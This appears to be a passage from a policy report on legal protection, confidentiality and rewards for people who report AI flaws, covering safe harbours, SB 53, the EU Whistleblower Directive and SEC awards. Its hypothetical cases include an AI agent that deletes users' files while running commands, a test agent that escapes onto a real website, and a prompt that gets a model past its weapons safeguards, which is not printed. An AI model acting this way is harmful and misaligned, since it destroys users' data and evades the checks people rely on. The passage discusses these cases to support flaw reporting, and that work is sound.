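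An oversight body does have some leverage, because developers want the details of a report. Under its bug bounty, GitHub shares the substance of a report with another affected company only if that company promises not to take legal action against the researcher. It reveals the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission. An oversight body could require the same promise before sharing session numbers, full transcripts and other details that might identify someone. When people are in danger, it should warn the developer about the flaw even without that promise, though the developer might then have to search its logs for the other details.

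### Publishing before the fix

Suppose Agent X's developer, which heard about the deletions on 12 November, tells the researcher in January that the fix will take until June. The researcher publishes an article in February as planned, warning users not to let the agent run commands without approval. The developer closes the researcher's account and threatens to sue.

Anthropic's policy shows how unclear a researcher's position can be. Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a flaw without "notice", which CyberScoop understands as notice from the company. That would effectively give Anthropic a veto over disclosure. But in the same policy, Anthropic supports the right to publish and writes, "We ask only to coordinate on the timing". A researcher who has waited three months and announced a date could reasonably claim to have coordinated, while the company could reply that it never agreed.

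A statute should treat a researcher's tests separately from the publication of their results. Tests that were careful and harmed nobody should stay protected whatever the researcher does later. If publishing before the developer had fixed the flaw removed that protection, the developer could silence the researcher indefinitely by never finishing the fix.

Safe harbours need separate conditions for publication. The researcher must have told the developer, waited for a set period and left out anything that would mainly help someone cause harm. The Agent X article meets these conditions, and more users would have lost their files during another four months of silence. Under the EU code, a developer normally can't delay an evaluator's publication for more than 30 working days. In this case, that period would have ended on 24 December.

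A researcher who posts the exact wording of the bioweapon prompt three days after reporting it, however, should have no protection for that post, even if the tests remain protected. The EU code allows a longer delay when publication would materially increase a systemic risk, as it clearly would here. The researcher could still publish immediately that the model's safeguards against weapons requests had failed.

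Some cases will fall between these two, and the developer shouldn't decide them. A researcher ought to be able to ask the oversight body whether a planned article is safe to publish, and to treat no reply within ten working days as a yes. Even without a new law, such an answer would be good evidence that the researcher had taken care. It might have helped Elvis Strazdiņš, a Latvian security expert who publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company. The police opened criminal proceedings against him in June 2026.

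### Attackers who claim good faith

Opponents of safe harbours worry that criminals will claim to be researchers when caught. Some surely will, and no one can tell intent from a prompt, since a student and a thief may type the same one.

The conditions in the table depend much less on intentions. An attacker who met them could do little harm, because they would have to use accounts in their own name, keep the agent offline, take almost no data and report the flaw within a week. The timing of the report matters most. To exclude attackers who report only once they are caught, protection should require the researcher to have reported before learning that anyone had noticed the tests, or at least to have registered a plan with the oversight body before testing.

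Extortion is easier to recognise. Neither HackerOne nor the Justice Department treats research as good faith if its purpose is to extort money from a product's owners. It is extortion to threaten to publish a flaw unless the company pays, but not to ask about a reward.

The law can also make the defendant prove good faith. A proposed amendment to the Computer Misuse Act, published by the UK Parliament, would require defendants to prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. This would make false claims harder, but an honest researcher might have to go through a trial to benefit from this defence. If a researcher has a dated receipt and complete logs, it would be fairer to presume good faith and leave the prosecutor to disprove it.

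An attacker could satisfy every condition of a safe harbour by reporting a flaw properly while secretly selling it, and the report would make them look respectable. A safe harbour should exclude anyone found to have done this, but the sale may never be discovered. Even then, the developer would have learned about the flaw from the report and could start fixing it.

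## Protecting and rewarding people who report

A safe harbour protects researchers from being punished for how they found a flaw. Laws against retaliation protect people who report one, but nearly all of these laws are meant for employees. A developer can't fire an outside reporter, but it can close their account, withdraw funding or end a contract.

| Person who reports | California's SB 53 and labour law | EU Whistleblower Directive | Proposed US federal act |
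|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee at a frontier developer | Protected for catastrophic dangers and breaches of law | Protected for breaches of the AI Act | Protected |
| Other employee there | Protected for breaches of law | Protected for breaches of the AI Act | Protected |
| Independent contractor | Not protected | Protected for breaches of the AI Act | Protected |
| Employee of an outside evaluation firm | Not protected | Protected if the firm works for the developer | Probably not protected |
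| Unconnected researcher or user | Not protected | Usually not protected | Not protected |

### SB 53's "covered employee"

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees can rely only on an older California law, which protects reports of legal violations.

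Nobody knows exactly who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI points out that stealing a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so "covered employee" might include everyone who works on information security. On a narrow reading, it includes only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer deciding whether to report can't be sure which reading a court would choose.

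Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed this, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that companies feared insiders would reveal proprietary information. That worry is reasonable for leaks to the press, but SB 53 protects only reports to the authorities or inside the company, so a contractor who wrote to the attorney general would have put few trade secrets at risk.

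SB 53's text lets a covered employee report a danger before it hurts anyone, although the same investigation concludes that the law protects nobody until harm occurs. A better criticism is that the danger has to be enormous. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the outlet that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough. An employee who expects a model to kill 40 people has no protection unless the developer has also broken a law. New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

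SB 53 also limits whom employees can tell about a catastrophic danger and still be protected. The list includes the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues, but not the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the state's reporting portal. An employee who uses the portal to report a danger that involves no violation of the law may therefore have no protection. The portal should warn employees of this and direct them to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

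Covered employees who qualify have a good chance in court because they need to show only that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees.

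The state's own penalty is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation. The smallest companies that count as large developers have roughly $500 million in yearly revenue, so they take in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

### The EU Directive and the federal bill

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who learn of a breach in a work-related context, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers and former employees. It also protects relatives and colleagues whom a company might punish instead. It forbids companies from retaliating by blacklisting someone or ending a supplier's contract early. If a reporter shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the company has to prove that it acted for another reason.

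According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date when the EU Whistleblower Directive would start to cover breaches of the AI Act. Before then, people who used the EU's whistleblower tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality for protection. Each EU country applies the Directive through its own law, so whistleblowers should check how their national law treats AI Act reports.

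The Directive's requirement of a work-related link leaves out chatbot users, but it may not exclude a university researcher whose job is to test models. This researcher learns of flaws through work, but the Directive also assumes that the reporter could face retaliation in that work. A researcher whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants could argue that they face this risk, but a court might not agree.

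The Directive also protects some people who go public, for example after the authorities have failed to act in time or when the danger is imminent, but SB 53 has no such rule.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has been in committee since Chuck Grassley and five other senators introduced it on 15 May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, but Congress hadn't passed it when they wrote in August. In October, three House members introduced another bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission supervises, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan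 Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

The Senate bill would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger, however many deaths it might cause. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but lists several gaps. The bill covers a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so a company could cite almost any response as a defense. It also leaves out breaches of state law, although the states have passed most of the rules on frontier AI. An employee who reported only a breach of SB 53 would get no federal protection.

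The bill offers double back pay but doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but a less prominent employee couldn't count on that.

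### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research firm that OpenAI had asked to study it. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

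ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also didn't link the dismissals to METR.

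Korbak gives a different account. He said OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that none of them went beyond what their jobs allowed. They add that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on.

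The other two cases involve different conduct. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and asked to have it removed, but the IT department didn't act. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

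Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. But it is hard to see how the policies could have been "clear" if the company was writing them during the investigation. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish, and the researchers may not know everything it found, so outsiders can't settle the matter from these statements.

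SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if he was right. METR isn't a public authority and had no authority over him, so telling METR about a danger is not a protected report. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives. That could count as an internal report, but only if he had warned them of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. The letter doesn't mention any report to a public authority.

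The case also matters for outside evaluators. METR could read OpenAI's transcripts but needed people inside the company to explain them. A developer could therefore weaken an evaluation by removing the evaluator's main contact, without ending the evaluator's contract. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissals to justify giving auditors less access, and ask OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside groups.

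Before an evaluation begins, the developer and the evaluator should agree in writing what staff may share and who decides doubtful cases. The agreement should also let the evaluator and the developer's staff take concerns to an oversight body. Legislators could also protect employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions in good faith.

### Evaluators and outside reporters

An employee of an evaluation firm can see a developer's unpublished test results but doesn't work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues conclude that, on a plain reading, the Senate bill would not protect this person from the developer. They propose covering any person or organisation that has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information.

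Whether people who report are protected can depend on how a law defines who is covered. In US financial law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. Two of the senators behind the law later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

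Developers can quietly punish an evaluator for reporting by not renewing its contract. Gitau and colleagues suggest borrowing a California rule under which courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report. This could encourage evaluators to file weak reports just before their contracts come up for renewal, so the presumption should apply only if the oversight body finds the report credible on a first reading. An evaluator that wins its retaliation claim should receive money for the lost work rather than a renewed contract, because forcing the two sides to keep working together would probably produce a poor evaluation.

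A researcher with no contract has even less protection. A law could stop a developer from cancelling a grant it has already promised, but could hardly require it to award the next one. An oversight body can replace some of what the researcher loses, for example with a small fund for model subscriptions and computing, since reproducing a reported agent failure can cost only a few dollars. The body can't replace early access to an unreleased model, so researchers who depend on that access will have the strongest reason to stay quiet.

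### Keeping a reporter's name secret

The law protects outsiders poorly, so keeping their names secret is often their best protection. Most staff don't need a reporter's name to assess the evidence. The oversight body can store names separately from reports, show them only to the case owner and one deputy, and record each time someone views a name. Pingen writes that the EU's AI Office encrypts whistleblowers' reports and restricts internal access to them. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to limit access to reports about developers' internal use of models, but has no similar rule for reports from the public.

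The accused company may also have a right to see the evidence. Under the EU Directive, an authority may reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent only when the law requires it and the requirement is necessary and proportionate, for instance to protect the company's right to defend itself. The authority must normally warn the whistleblower first and explain why. People who use the public complaint tool usually lack this safeguard.

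Evidence can identify the person who supplied it even after their name is removed. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission documents about the company's illegal sales practices. The Commission gave Roche edited copies, which helped the company work out who had supplied them. Swiss police arrested Adams when he next entered the country. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses because it had failed to warn him that Roche was considering a criminal complaint.

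The SEC made a similar mistake while investigating the trading firm Pipeline. According to a 2012 report in The Wall Street Journal, an SEC lawyer showed an executive a notebook from the agency's source, and the executive recognised the handwriting.

The exact prompt quoted in an AI report can identify the person who made the report, even if the oversight body has deleted their name. Suppose a researcher reports a test in which they sent Agent X the same request to free disk space 20 times on 10 November. Perhaps 2,000 people asked for the same thing that day, but only one account is likely to have sent those exact words 20 times. The developer could find that account in its logs within minutes.

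Staff can often avoid this by reproducing the behaviour from their own account and sending the developer that session's number. They need the reporter's session, and so the reporter's consent, only when the behaviour is too rare to reproduce or the dispute is about that particular conversation.

Public records laws can also expose the identities of people who report. SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports and reports from covered employees from disclosure under these laws, but a researcher's report of a flaw that has hurt nobody may be neither. Other exemptions might apply to such a report, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee it.

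The law also protects people who report unevenly in published summaries. The attorney general's yearly report on whistleblowers must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. The emergency office must anonymise its information about incidents, but the list of what it must leave out doesn't mention the people who reported them.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

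US aviation offers people who report confidentiality and a limited promise not to punish them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain about six weeks earlier after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

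The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports. NASA knows about aviation and has no power to punish pilots.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Experienced analysts read each report and can phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the name and other identifying details and return the part of the form that shows who sent it, which is dated and serves as proof of filing. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can fix it, without revealing the source.

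The FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if these conditions are met:

- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of competence or qualifications.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

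NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. It keeps reporters' identities confidential in all other cases, and says it has never revealed one. It has received about 100,000 reports a year in recent years, and over two million in total.

These numbers show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how often a hazard occurs. Reporting is voluntary, NASA doesn't verify most accounts, and some people file minor reports to protect themselves from a penalty. Once analysts remove a reporter's name, they can't ask that person any more questions.

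An AI oversight body could copy only part of this system. The FAA's offer is valuable to pilots because the agency controls the penalty they fear, but outside users and researchers who report AI problems mostly fear what the developer might do.

The design better suits testers who have made a mistake themselves. The body could promise not to penalize a researcher who reports within ten days that their agent escaped onto a real website. Others could then learn from the error, though the promise wouldn't bind the website's owner or prosecutors.

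Anonymising reports would also be harder than in aviation. The FAA handles tens of thousands of flights a day, so removing the date and flight number from a near-miss report can hide who filed it and still leave the report useful. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and perhaps five outside evaluators have seen a particular unreleased model, so the details of a report could reveal who wrote it. Investigators may also need the logs that identify the reporter. A neutral office could withhold the reporter's name from investigators, relay their questions, and delete the name when the case closes.

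### What the SEC's awards have achieved

Some authorities pay people to report. The SEC pays a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects if their original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. An outsider who uncovers a fraud by analysing public data can qualify, and can stay anonymous by applying through a lawyer.

In the year to September 2024, the SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 whistleblowers, with $98 million of it going to two of them. It receives many thousands of tips a year, so only a small share of the people who report receive an award, and a few of those awards are very large. Yearly tips have risen about ninefold since the 2012 financial year, though much of the increase comes from two people who each send thousands.

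Better evidence on quality comes from an older US law, the False Claims Act, which lets people sue companies for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. In a 2010 study of 216 large corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where this law often applies, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

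A 2021 study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used court rulings that made whistleblower lawsuits more or less rewarding to examine the effect of financial rewards. When rewards became more attractive, people filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Those shares should have fallen if money had attracted mainly bad claims.

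British financial regulators were more sceptical in 2014, when they reviewed the American programmes and found no evidence that rewards had increased the number or quality of reports. The 2021 study weakens that conclusion but doesn't show that rewards would work for AI flaws. People who sue under the False Claims Act usually need a lawyer, and a lawyer who works for a share of the proceeds has good reason to reject weak cases. The curl project paid rewards without any such screening and received large numbers of invented reports. Rewards probably improve quality only when people lose something by making a bad claim.

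### Paying for reports that lead to no fine

The SEC's formula would rarely work under SB 53. A developer's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a case with one violation could not exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without the threshold, the award would be at most $300,000. Someone who reported the bioweapon prompt would probably get nothing, because a weak safeguard doesn't necessarily break the Act. Awards based on fines would therefore pay people for evidence of false statements and missed deadlines, but not for evidence of some of the most dangerous flaws.

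Tying awards to the size of the fine could also reward delay. A fraud that grows for another year may lead to a larger fine, and so a larger award, which is why the SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably. AI oversight bodies should set awards so that a researcher never earns more by waiting until someone is hurt.

A fixed award avoids both problems. An oversight body could publish an award amount for each severity level and pay when its staff confirm the flaw, whether or not the developer broke a law. If 20 serious reports arrived each month and each earned $10,000, the awards would cost $2.4 million a year. Large developers could fund the awards through a fee, as they will for New York's new office.

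The body would still need a filter. Suppose someone uses AI to write a report in ten minutes, and the report has a 1% chance of earning $5,000. The expected income is $50 per report, or $300 an hour, so the body would probably receive many such reports. If anyone who wants an award must leave a $100 deposit, and loses it if the evidence turns out to be invented, the sender can expect to lose $49 per report, assuming all the unsuccessful ones are invented. A researcher with genuine logs gets the deposit back even if staff can't reproduce the flaw.

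Anyone who isn't asking for money should be able to report without paying a deposit. Otherwise the scheme would turn away a user who lost backups and only wants somebody to know about it.

Insiders need an additional rule, because an employee whose job is to find flaws might withhold the most valuable ones from their employer to claim an award. The SEC generally requires compliance staff to report internally and then wait 120 days before they can claim an award. A shorter wait would suit reports about AI, with no wait when lives are in danger.

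No one has tested fixed awards from an AI oversight body, and many researchers already report flaws for free. The body could begin by paying for reports of one kind of flaw for a year, such as safeguards that fail to block weapons requests. It should then compare the number of confirmed flaws and the share of invented reports with the previous year's figures, and with the figures for a similar kind of flaw it hadn't paid for.
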